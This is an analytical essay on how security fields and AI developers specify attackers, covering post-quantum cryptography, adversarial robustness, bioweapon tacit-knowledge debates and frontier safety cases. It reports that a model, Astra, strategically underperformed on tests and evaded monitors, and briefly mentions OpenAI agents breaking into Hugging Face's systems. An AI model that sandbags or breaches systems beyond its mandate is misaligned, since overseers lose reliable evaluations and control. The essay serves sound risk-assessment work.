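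Ryan says the result does not yet break the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects the attack to improve in the near future, but leaves open whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so their owners can replace a broken scheme quickly.

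On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. But it also urged organisations to move to them faster, and called it prudent and urgent to re-evaluate its projections in light of what AI can now do. The day before, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had advised organisations to keep to their existing timelines (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

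A separate discovery may explain some of the American urgency. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on December 2 that AI companies had told the US government about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. US agencies said the weaknesses posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said they now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

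The two reassurances differ in how much an outsider can check. For the lattice attack, anyone can read the method, the systems it applies to and a lower limit on its cost. For the weaknesses in current use, Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have a good reason, since publishing would help attackers before everyone has switched. But the public can't tell whether "no immediate threat" means that an attack would cost a billion dollars, or that only two companies know how to do it. An assurance based on cost would depend on prices, while one based on secrecy would last only until somebody else made the same discovery.

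Anthropic found no better way for ordinary computers to attack mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on the less efficient "unstructured" kind. The Cryptography Incident Review Group considers these failed attacks, together with new proofs about unstructured lattices, meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. It also asked AI labs to report what they tried, which systems they couldn't break and how much effort they put into each.

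### The same rule in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers took up this practice later. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues say a paper on a new defence should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker might want a system that labels photographs to give any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. Knowledge covers whether the attacker has seen the model's parameters and knows how the defence works. Capabilities include how much the attacker can alter the picture. A defence that works against an attacker who can change a few pixels slightly could fail against one who can change all of them.

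They also applied Kerckhoffs's principle, which is that researchers should assume the attacker knows the defence, and should keep secret only things that are easy to replace, like a key. Without this assumption, a defence may look strong just because nobody has studied it yet.

AI companies have adopted similar advice for misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers state the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and the range of attackers they have in mind, from novices to advanced groups. Zhang, whose six-attribute profile includes much the same information, finds that developers still often leave these assumptions unstated.

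*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences for language models against persistent attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported almost no successful attacks.

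## How does biosecurity judge who could carry out an attack?

Biosecurity specialists grade attackers mainly by their existing laboratory skills. They rely on a few historical cases, a few government experiments, and interviews with people who once worked in weapons programmes, because nobody can responsibly test a biological attack the way an evaluator can attack a smart card and score the effort it took.

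### From novice to state programme

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, divides people into three classes in the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. In Zhang's summary, novices have a general education but no specific or practical expertise. Sub-experts have advanced theoretical knowledge of a relevant discipline but have never worked on weapons. Experts have both theoretical knowledge and practical experience of weapons work.

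Under this demanding definition of an expert, a professor of virology with thirty years in civilian laboratories would be only a sub-expert. Two people can disagree about whether AI helps "experts" because one means anyone with a PhD and the other means former weapons scientists.

The other common scale runs from a lone individual to a state programme. Zhang's version has five levels: one to four people who do every job themselves, a group of up to about 12 with an informal leader, an organisation of 12 to 30 with defined roles, an organisation of 30 to 100 with a central command, and an institution of 100 or more that keeps its knowledge when individuals leave. Much of this scale comes from research on 254 cases of terrorist organisation between 1970 and 2007.

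An attacker can rank high on one scale without ranking high on the other. A large organisation may have nobody with weapons experience, while a single government scientist may have plenty of relevant skill. The two cases specialists cite most often are close to these extremes.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make and use biological weapons between 1990 and 1993. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls this the most extensive non-state programme discovered so far. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, though the cult killed people with chemical weapons, most notoriously on the Tokyo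 subway in 1995.

*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to the older literature on unconventional weapons, observed that people on both sides of the argument about bioterrorism cite Aum. In Bleek's account, the cult had money, buildings and some relevant training, so its failure suggests that bioterrorism is harder than people often claim. But Bleek thinks the cult's bungling contributed as much to the failure as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. Repeated failure also didn't discourage the cult.

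Aum's failed attempts are very weak statistical evidence. They shared the same leaders and many of the same mistakes, so they count as roughly one trial. At 95% confidence, one failure is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%, and even three independent failures would allow 63%. The reasons for the failure are more informative. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row. At its launch, Danzig said that the biological work requires "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the programme had trained in a related field and, in Bleek's account, lacked that feel.

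The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher with about two decades of experience, carried out the attack alone. Ivins died in 2008, before a trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the material came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker needed no organisation and little money, because his career in a government laboratory had already given him the skill, equipment and access.

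Early forecasts based on these fears did badly. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American figures expected terrorists to cause a mass-casualty event with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum, no biological attack on that scale had happened. This could mean that few people were able to carry one out or that few wanted to, and we can't tell which from the absence of attacks.

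### Two government tests

The US government has also given hard tasks to ordinary specialists to see how far they would get. In 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked physicists with new PhDs and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using public information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. By the time it ended in 1967, three physicists had put in about three person-years of work and produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

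The physicists produced only a paper design, so they didn't have to obtain any material, build anything or hide from anyone. They could also describe an experiment and have experienced weapons staff work out the result, which is better feedback than most real attackers would get.

In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ouagrham-Gormley mentions research from the 1990s in which American weapons scientists said that turning a civilian physicist into a weapons physicist takes five to ten years. This is compatible with the Livermore result, because producing one credible design is a much smaller achievement than becoming a fully trained member of a working programme. Estimates of the time required depend on which of these counts as success.

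The other test, Project Bachus, was about biology. In 1999 and 2000, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a small team set up a production facility with commercially available equipment to see whether the activity could be detected. The team spent about $1.6 million and produced a harmless stand-in organism, apparently without its purchases arousing suspicion. The New York Times revealed the project in September 2001.

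Bachus succeeded and cost no more than Aum was willing to spend, which is a reason not to treat Aum's failure as a measure of what a few million dollars can buy. But the Bachus team had government backing, faced no risk of prison, and handled nothing dangerous. The project also tested only one part of what a weapon would require. Both experiments show that people with a certain level of training could complete a particular stage, but neither tested whether such people could complete every stage.

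### Attackers who change their plans

After the anthrax letters, the Department of Homeland Security began to calculate the national risk of bioterrorism. The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reviewed the first assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). The department had described an attack as a chain of events and asked experts for the probability of each one. Some of those events were the attacker's decisions, such as what to use and where. The council objected to treating these decisions as random, because terrorists choose what suits their aims and may choose differently after seeing what the defenders have done.

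How much a defence helps can depend on whether the attacker adapts to it. Suppose a shop has four doors, and a burglar who tries any one of them has a 40% chance of getting in. The owner then makes one door impossible to open. If the burglar picks a door at random, the chance of a break-in falls to 30%. If the burglar checks the doors first and picks one of the other three, it stays at 40%.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose one of four doors gives way 80% of the time and the others 10%. A burglar who picks a door at random gets in 27.5% of the time, but one who spots the weak door gets in 80% of the time. Strengthening that door to match the others lowers both figures to 10%, a reduction four times as large for the burglar who spots it.

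The council recommended models that treat the attacker's choices as decisions, and advised against using the assessment to make policy until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. These recommendations were sound, but a model goes too far if it assumes that attackers know which option is best, since Aum clearly didn't. Real attackers fall somewhere between the random burglar and the observant one, and good advice from a colleague or an AI model would make them more like the observant one.

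### Why tacit knowledge is supposed to stop newcomers

The most influential argument that biological attacks are infeasible for most people concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example in the Hear This Idea interview. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists thought the figures were made up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method, which involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. Western scientists had used animal grease, while the Soviets had run the thread behind their ears or under their noses to pick up skin oil. Even knowing this, the British scientists needed about a year to match the Soviet results.

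Zhang uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is something people could write down but usually don't, like the tip about skin oil. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, like riding a bicycle, and takes practice however good the instructions are. Communal knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together, and no single member has all of it.

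Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that newcomers would need all of these. The main historical evidence comes from the Soviet weapons programme. One Soviet facility received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, yet took five years to produce it. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site then took three more years.

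Having expert staff didn't solve the problem. In the interview, Ouagrham-Gormley describes another Soviet facility that recruited leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with weapons scientists training them. American weapons scientists, who had no predecessors to learn from, said it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. By Ouagrham-Gormley's count, only the Soviet Union and the United States ever succeeded, and their success was limited.

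Secrecy makes all this harder. People pass on tacit knowledge by working side by side for months, whereas a covert programme tries to keep its staff apart so that no one knows too much. The threat of an inspection or police raid can also make a programme stop work, move equipment or destroy its records. A lone attacker doesn't have to keep secrets from colleagues but has nobody to learn from. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera similarly argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, which reading the whole internet can't replace.

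According to Ouagrham-Gormley, AI does little to change this. It provides only instructions, which may contain errors that a novice wouldn't know enough to notice. Even correct instructions have to be adapted to local conditions. A weapon also requires several stages of work with different skills, so help with the first stage is weak evidence that someone could complete the last.

Some of the people who built biological weapons had forgotten how difficult it was. Soon after the anthrax letters, Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could build one, and the scientist said it would be easy. When she asked the scientist to go through the process stage by stage, the scientist kept thinking of other things the terrorists would need to know, and finally admitted that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted similarly. This is a good reason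 to distrust an expert who quickly says that terrorists could do it. However, the scientists may have been describing the weapons their own programmes built, and a terrorist might settle for a much less capable one.

### SecureBio's reply

In October 2026, researchers at SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing biological catastrophes, published a direct reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026). They argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean everything from handling basic equipment to the judgement of a senior scientist, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle and takes years to acquire, but think the simplest route to serious harm requires only basic laboratory skills.

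Their estimates don't contradict Ouagrham-Gormley's history as much as the title suggests.

| Who is learning | What they are learning | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Jia and colleagues |
| Beginner | Carrying out a written procedure and recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Jia and colleagues |
| Beginner | Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years | Jia and colleagues |
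| Beginner | Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | Jia and colleagues |
| Leading virologists, with weapons scientists to train them | Weapons work | About five years | Hear This Idea |
| US weapons scientists, with no predecessors | Weapons work | About two decades | Hear This Idea |

The first four rows are estimates by scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not the results of a trial. Jia and colleagues support the estimates by noting that many people learn these skills. US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. Amateurs have also done genetic experiments at home. This is good evidence that basic skills are common, but weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret, because most of these people had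 teachers, suppliers and colleagues, and no reason to hide their work.

Other critics argue from the behaviour of actual terrorists. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, taught himself difficult practical chemistry without an apprenticeship. Bleek notes that Breivik also wrote about biological weapons, though there is no evidence that he obtained any. The case suggests that a determined person can acquire some kinds of somatic knowledge alone, but it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

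AI has probably already weakened one part of the barrier, the need for weak tacit knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Zhang describes, consists of 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists about problems that come up in laboratory work. The best models of 2025 scored about 45%, compared with about 22% for human virologists answering questions in their own specialities. A model that can answer such questions can supply a lot of weak tacit knowledge, because people can put this kind of knowledge into words. The test doesn't show that someone reading the answers could carry them out.

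Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio disagree mostly because they have different attacks in mind. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence covers weapons that take a team and several stages of production to make, and that must be reliable enough for an army to use. It strongly supports the claim that a lone novice could not reproduce a Soviet weapon with a chatbot's help. SecureBio's reply is about an attacker who needs only basic skills and has months to learn them. If such an attack could cause mass casualties, the history of state programmes would offer little reassurance. SecureBio has good reason not to explain publicly which attacks it means, but outsiders therefore cannot check the most important step in its argument.

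Neither argument about beginners applies to a trained insider. In the FBI's account, the person who sent the anthrax letters had spent years acquiring the relevant skills with public funding. The tacit-knowledge argument correctly implies that such a person was more dangerous than all of Aum.

The length of the attempt also matters. The novices studied by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks, near the low end of SecureBio's range for learning to carry out a procedure. An attacker with a year would be well into that range, but would probably still lack expert judgement. The podcast's host told Ouagrham-Gormley that people and tasks vary so much that it is hard to rule out success for someone with a given number of months and dollars. She agreed that assessments should be more specific about what is possible and for whom, and said they should start from what the person already knows. Her examples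 were a terrorist with no background, a civilian biologist and a former weapons scientist.

### Are novices or experts the bigger worry?

The case for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. A commenter on an online forum illustrated this with a deliberately crude calculation. If one person in a million would kill millions of people given the chance, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the country's roughly 200,000 biology PhDs.

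On those figures, an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to produce the same expected number of successes. That ratio is high but not absurd. It would hold if a novice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and an expert had a 15% chance. Which group would produce more successes depends almost entirely on the success rates, which nobody knows, and on the assumption that malice is equally common in both groups.

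The calculation also leaves out the people in between. If US institutions had awarded biology degrees at the 2022 rate for thirty years, there would be about four million graduates, ignoring deaths and people with more than one degree. By the same one-in-a-million rule, about four of them would be malicious. That is far fewer than the 300 novices, but these four would already have some of the necessary training.

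According to the reply on the forum, experts benefit from AI first. They know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may need help with only one or two specific problems. By the time a model can guide a complete novice, it may have been helping more skilled people for a long time. A developer that tests only whether its model helps novices would then get its warning late. The reply's other points were that Aum's programme had leaders with advanced degrees and that an expert's attack would probably do more damage.

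Both arguments can be right, because one is about how many attackers there are and the other is about who becomes more dangerous first. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher interviewed by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the field has focused too much on novices and should worry more about people with intermediate skills. The distinction between kinds of tacit knowledge supports his view. If AI mainly supplies knowledge that people can put into words, it should most help those who lack only that. Someone with intermediate skills already has hands-on skill and often a laboratory, while a beginner with the same advice still has to acquire both.

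Studies focus on novices partly for practical reasons. Undergraduates are cheap to recruit, and people with no laboratory experience are similar enough to compare in groups. Virologists may differ so much from one another that the results of a small trial would mainly depend on who ended up in which group. Researchers could instead compare each expert's performance on two harmless tasks of similar difficulty, one done with the model and one without, and vary the order between experts.

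Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), an article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, lists as an open question how much of the barrier to an attack is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time to repeat experiments. It says AI mainly helps with knowledge. The balance probably differs for each class of attacker, so a single estimate of the barrier would not show which attackers to worry about.

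### Whom Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents what the company believes is the first evidence from a private company of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons development. In the five biology cases it describes, working scientists used Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it, for research that could have both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats.

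The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but used only Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the benefit limited and mainly clerical. In another case, a newer model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. A separate review of 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls "adversarial state institutions" found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

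Jetelina introduced the five cases as people trying to use AI to do harm, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody can tell from the published evidence whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The scientists might have tried to get around Anthropic's restrictions because they wanted secrecy, or just because they wanted the best available tools. Koblentz would want to know about their publications, funding and institutions before drawing a conclusion.

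Intentions are especially hard to judge in a state programme because the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

We can't tell from these cases whether more would-be attackers are novices or experts. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a search of activity linked to state institutions will naturally find scientists. A novice who asked a crude question, got a refusal and gave up probably wouldn't appear in such a report. But the cases show that skilled people have broken the rules to get this kind of help.

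They also exposed a limit of Anthropic's biological safety filter, which the company had designed mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential. When a specialist's work could lead to either a medicine or a weapon, Anthropic often can't tell from the text of a request which one the person wants. The company concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

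## Which attackers do AI developers assume when they rule out a danger?

Anthropic designed its biological filter mainly to stop novices, but the users in its five published cases were working scientists. Any developer that uses test results to show that a model is safe must also guess who will try to misuse it. Some developers describe this attacker in detail, others use a label such as "low-skilled", and a few give no description.

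### The inability argument, step by step

Companies in nuclear power, aviation and the railways write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drafted an outline of one for AI and cyberattacks. It is an inability argument, meaning a case that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. It has five steps:

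1. The developer divides cyberattacks into familiar kinds and new kinds. Nobody can write tests for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for the new kinds the developer promises to watch for them and take the model offline if necessary.
2. For the familiar kinds, the developer lists scenarios, each with an actor, a harm vector (the type of attack) and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
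3. The developer chooses test tasks to stand in for each scenario, such as exercises in which the player has to recover a hidden string of text from a computer system. It also sets a pass mark. In the example, this is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker.
4. Testers measure how well the model does on the tasks, alone or with a person using it.
5. If the results stay below the pass mark in every scenario, the developer concludes that the risk is acceptable.

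People implicitly make this argument whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe, according to *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that helped write the template.

The effort a developer expects from attackers affects which scenarios it considers, where it sets the pass mark, and how hard its testers push the model. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough for scenarios with unsophisticated attackers, while sophisticated ones call for the best methods available. This is reasonable, but it makes the assumption count twice, because a developer who assumes a weak attacker will also test less hard, and is then more likely to find that the model can't do the task.

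The template also lets developers focus on the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning works better for a model acting alone than for one assisting people, because a specialist may benefit from help that a beginner can't use.

Goemans and colleagues list several ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. Testers may choose tasks the model is bad at, because their employer wants to release the model. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know which scenarios to test. A state may have private data for training the model further, and other users may find better ways to use the model and tell nobody.

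Another defeater is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes tests in which Astra strategically underperformed without being detected. The testers had pushed it to evade their monitors, so the results are evidence of its ability to sandbag rather than its tendency to. But that ability makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability being tested.

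The template's measure of uplift also leaves out any increase in the number of attacks, which Goemans and colleagues suggest for further research.

Even a good argument of this kind depends on many parts being right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a seven-component fragment of the cyber template. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the conclusion depends on all of them, so separate lines of evidence for the same point could improve the figure. A low figure would mean that the developer had not shown the model to be safe, not that the model was dangerous.

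### Attackers in the developers' policies

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood on April 21, 2026. These policies set out what the companies will do if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. The table gives most of the results, for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for cyberattacks.

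| Developer | Attackers in CBRN scenarios | Attackers in cyber scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | From people with basic technical backgrounds to well-resourced, well-staffed groups | None |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | "Even a determined actor" |
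| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | From small cells with low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups with high skill | None, but a comparison with work that takes expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | People with a science or engineering education, and experts with PhDs | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
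| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background, experts and terrorists | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia | None | None |

Magic's description is the most useful because a researcher could test it by recruiting talented undergraduates, giving them the time and the computing, and having them attack a simulated target. The description is a little odd, since few students have $1 million, which is the most that RAND allows for a crime syndicate's operation. But it shows that Magic was worried about money making up for a lack of experience.

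A label such as "well-resourced" is much less useful to a tester, because it could mean a group with $100,000 or a government with $1 billion. Even descriptions of beginners differ. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, whereas G42's beginner has had only an introduction to biology, so the same claim about beginners would mean different things at the two companies.

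Google DeepMind also argues that the people who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing a model at the level of RAND's OC3 groups. This may be true of them, but they may not need to steal the model themselves, because a more capable group could steal it and sell or publish it.

Zhang also points out that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major open-weight developers have mostly not published such descriptions, although they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

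A company needs to define how much risk it accepts, even if it describes the attacker precisely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve company policies against standards from other high-risk industries, and all of them got less than 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Magic's policy, for example, refers to an undergraduate having "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, which could mean 5% or 50%.

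Eight of the twelve policies were more than a year old when Zhang surveyed them. OpenAI has since added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the new framework covers new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

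In August, OpenAI began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework as well, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the breach, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The September report on Astra still used the existing thresholds, including the one about novices.

### Elicitation is an assumption about the attacker

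Several developers say they want their tests to match what real attackers would do. Microsoft's policy calls for eliciting a model's capabilities with the resources available to attackers, and OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects from people trying to misuse a model. To follow either rule, testers have to decide how many tries the attacker gets, which tools and how much computing power the attacker has, and how much further the attacker can train the model.

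Zhang asks whether a test should count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five tries or once in a hundred. A model that succeeds on 2% of independent tries has about a 10% chance of solving the task within five tries and an 87% chance within a hundred. Either test could be right, depending on how much time and money the attacker has.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it ten long cyberattack exercises. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. Solving an exercise at least once matters more than the average if the attacker can keep trying without being noticed.

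Time limits also affect whether a test finds a danger. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had web access and could run up to 64 sub-agents, copies that work on parts of a task. Experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to compromise a version of a widely used web browser that lacked some of the usual protections, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. It needed another 12 hours to compromise the official release.

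In Irregular's tests, by contrast, no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The targets and set-ups differed, so the contrast doesn't prove that OpenAI's testers succeeded because they tried harder. But someone who read only Irregular's results could easily have concluded that Astra couldn't successfully attack well-protected software.

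Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and refused many of the others. The expert baseline was 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, Astra's score rose to 90%. Its score for someone who got past the refusals would be between 63% and 90%, and OpenAI sensibly used the higher figure.

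Safety reports often don't give readers enough information to compare the testers' effort with an attacker's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM standard and found that none did well at listing elicitation conditions in detail. Without that list, people outside the company can't tell whether the testers worked only as hard as a curious student or as hard as a government laboratory.

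### A worst-case attacker for gpt-oss

In a study in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI assumed an unusually strong attacker with technical skill, strong infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget. OpenAI then acted as this attacker and tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

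OpenAI concluded that even the altered model did not reach the level the company calls High. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help with known severe threats. The altered model's results were close to those of other models. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI accepted that the release could add some new biological capability.

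Testing a model after a skilled team has altered it supports an infeasibility claim much better than testing the model as released. If the model is open-weight, only one skilled team has to alter it, because that team can share the altered version with everyone else. A developer that tested only what novices could do by themselves would miss this risk.

The conclusion still depends on when it was reached. OpenAI assumed an attacker who was strong by the standards of August 2025, but anyone who downloaded gpt-oss that year can use it with the tools, data and training methods of 2026. Much better equipped attackers will be able to use the model for as long as someone keeps a copy. Goemans and colleagues make a related point in their template, which calls for more foresight in a safety case for an open model.

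### What developers say they cannot rule out

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as saying that any one-time attempt at elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's abilities. OpenAI repeats this in its report on Astra and adds that more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out abilities its tests missed.

This is a serious problem for the inability argument. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, because the model has done the dangerous thing or something close to it. But to show that a model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound, which it can get only by assuming that attackers won't do much better than its testers did. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, similarly told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

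The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive tests. It warned that ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" under current methods. The danger is harder to rule out for this kind of attacker because a state programme can supply the laboratories, the staff and much of the knowledge. Even modest help from a model might therefore matter, and modest help is hard to detect in a test.

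The AI Security Institute expects this difficulty to grow. As a model's scores approach a threshold, small doubts about the tests and the threshold matter more, so confidence in the inability argument should fall. The institute thinks developers of more capable models will also have to base their arguments on safeguards.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability OpenAI defines. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. OpenAI was right to act before it had proof.

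The definition of Critical hardly involves a human attacker. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. At that level, an attacker needs little technical skill but must still get access to the model, pay for the computing and get past the safeguards.

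In biology, OpenAI still ruled out the Critical level for Astra. A model would reach that level by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI ran four tests in which Astra had to predict the results of biological experiments. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, and its closest result was 0.528 against 0.600.

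These tests are reasonable evidence that Astra lacks some of the skills involved, and OpenAI ran most of them on a version trained not to refuse. But the thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI drew on a survey of only 14 outside experts for three of the four. OpenAI also tested the model without an expert's help, although one of the two dangers is an expert and a model working together. An expert who knew which predictions to distrust might find a model very useful even if it scored badly by itself.

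Low scores can also be hard to interpret. On an older test that OpenAI is now retiring, each question had five candidates and exactly one right answer, but the model wasn't told how many were right. Astra scored 0%, while its less capable predecessor scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would score about 20%. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why Astra scored below chance, so the test's format probably contributed.

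OpenAI has since proposed more formal arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each generation of models brings new abilities that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

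### The cost of assuming the worst

Developers have a good reason not to assume the strongest attacker every time. If a company had to show that its model would be useless to a thousand government specialists with several years and a billion dollars, it could probably never release a capable model. Doctors, programmers and people who defend computer networks would lose a useful tool, and the government might build its own model anyway.

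Precautions have already had some of these drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this includes work by government agencies and businesses to fix weaknesses in their own systems, at a time when attacks using AI are increasing. Open-weight models also have benefits, since outside researchers can study them and look for faults.

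However, this is an argument for accepting some risk, and it doesn't justify describing a weaker attacker than the one the company expects. Goemans and colleagues separate the two in their template, where somebody first decides how much risk is acceptable, given the benefits, and the developer then argues that the model stays within that limit. A company that believes a model is worth releasing even though a state could misuse it should say so. Other people can then disagree with that judgement, which they can't do if the company has quietly left states out of its tests.

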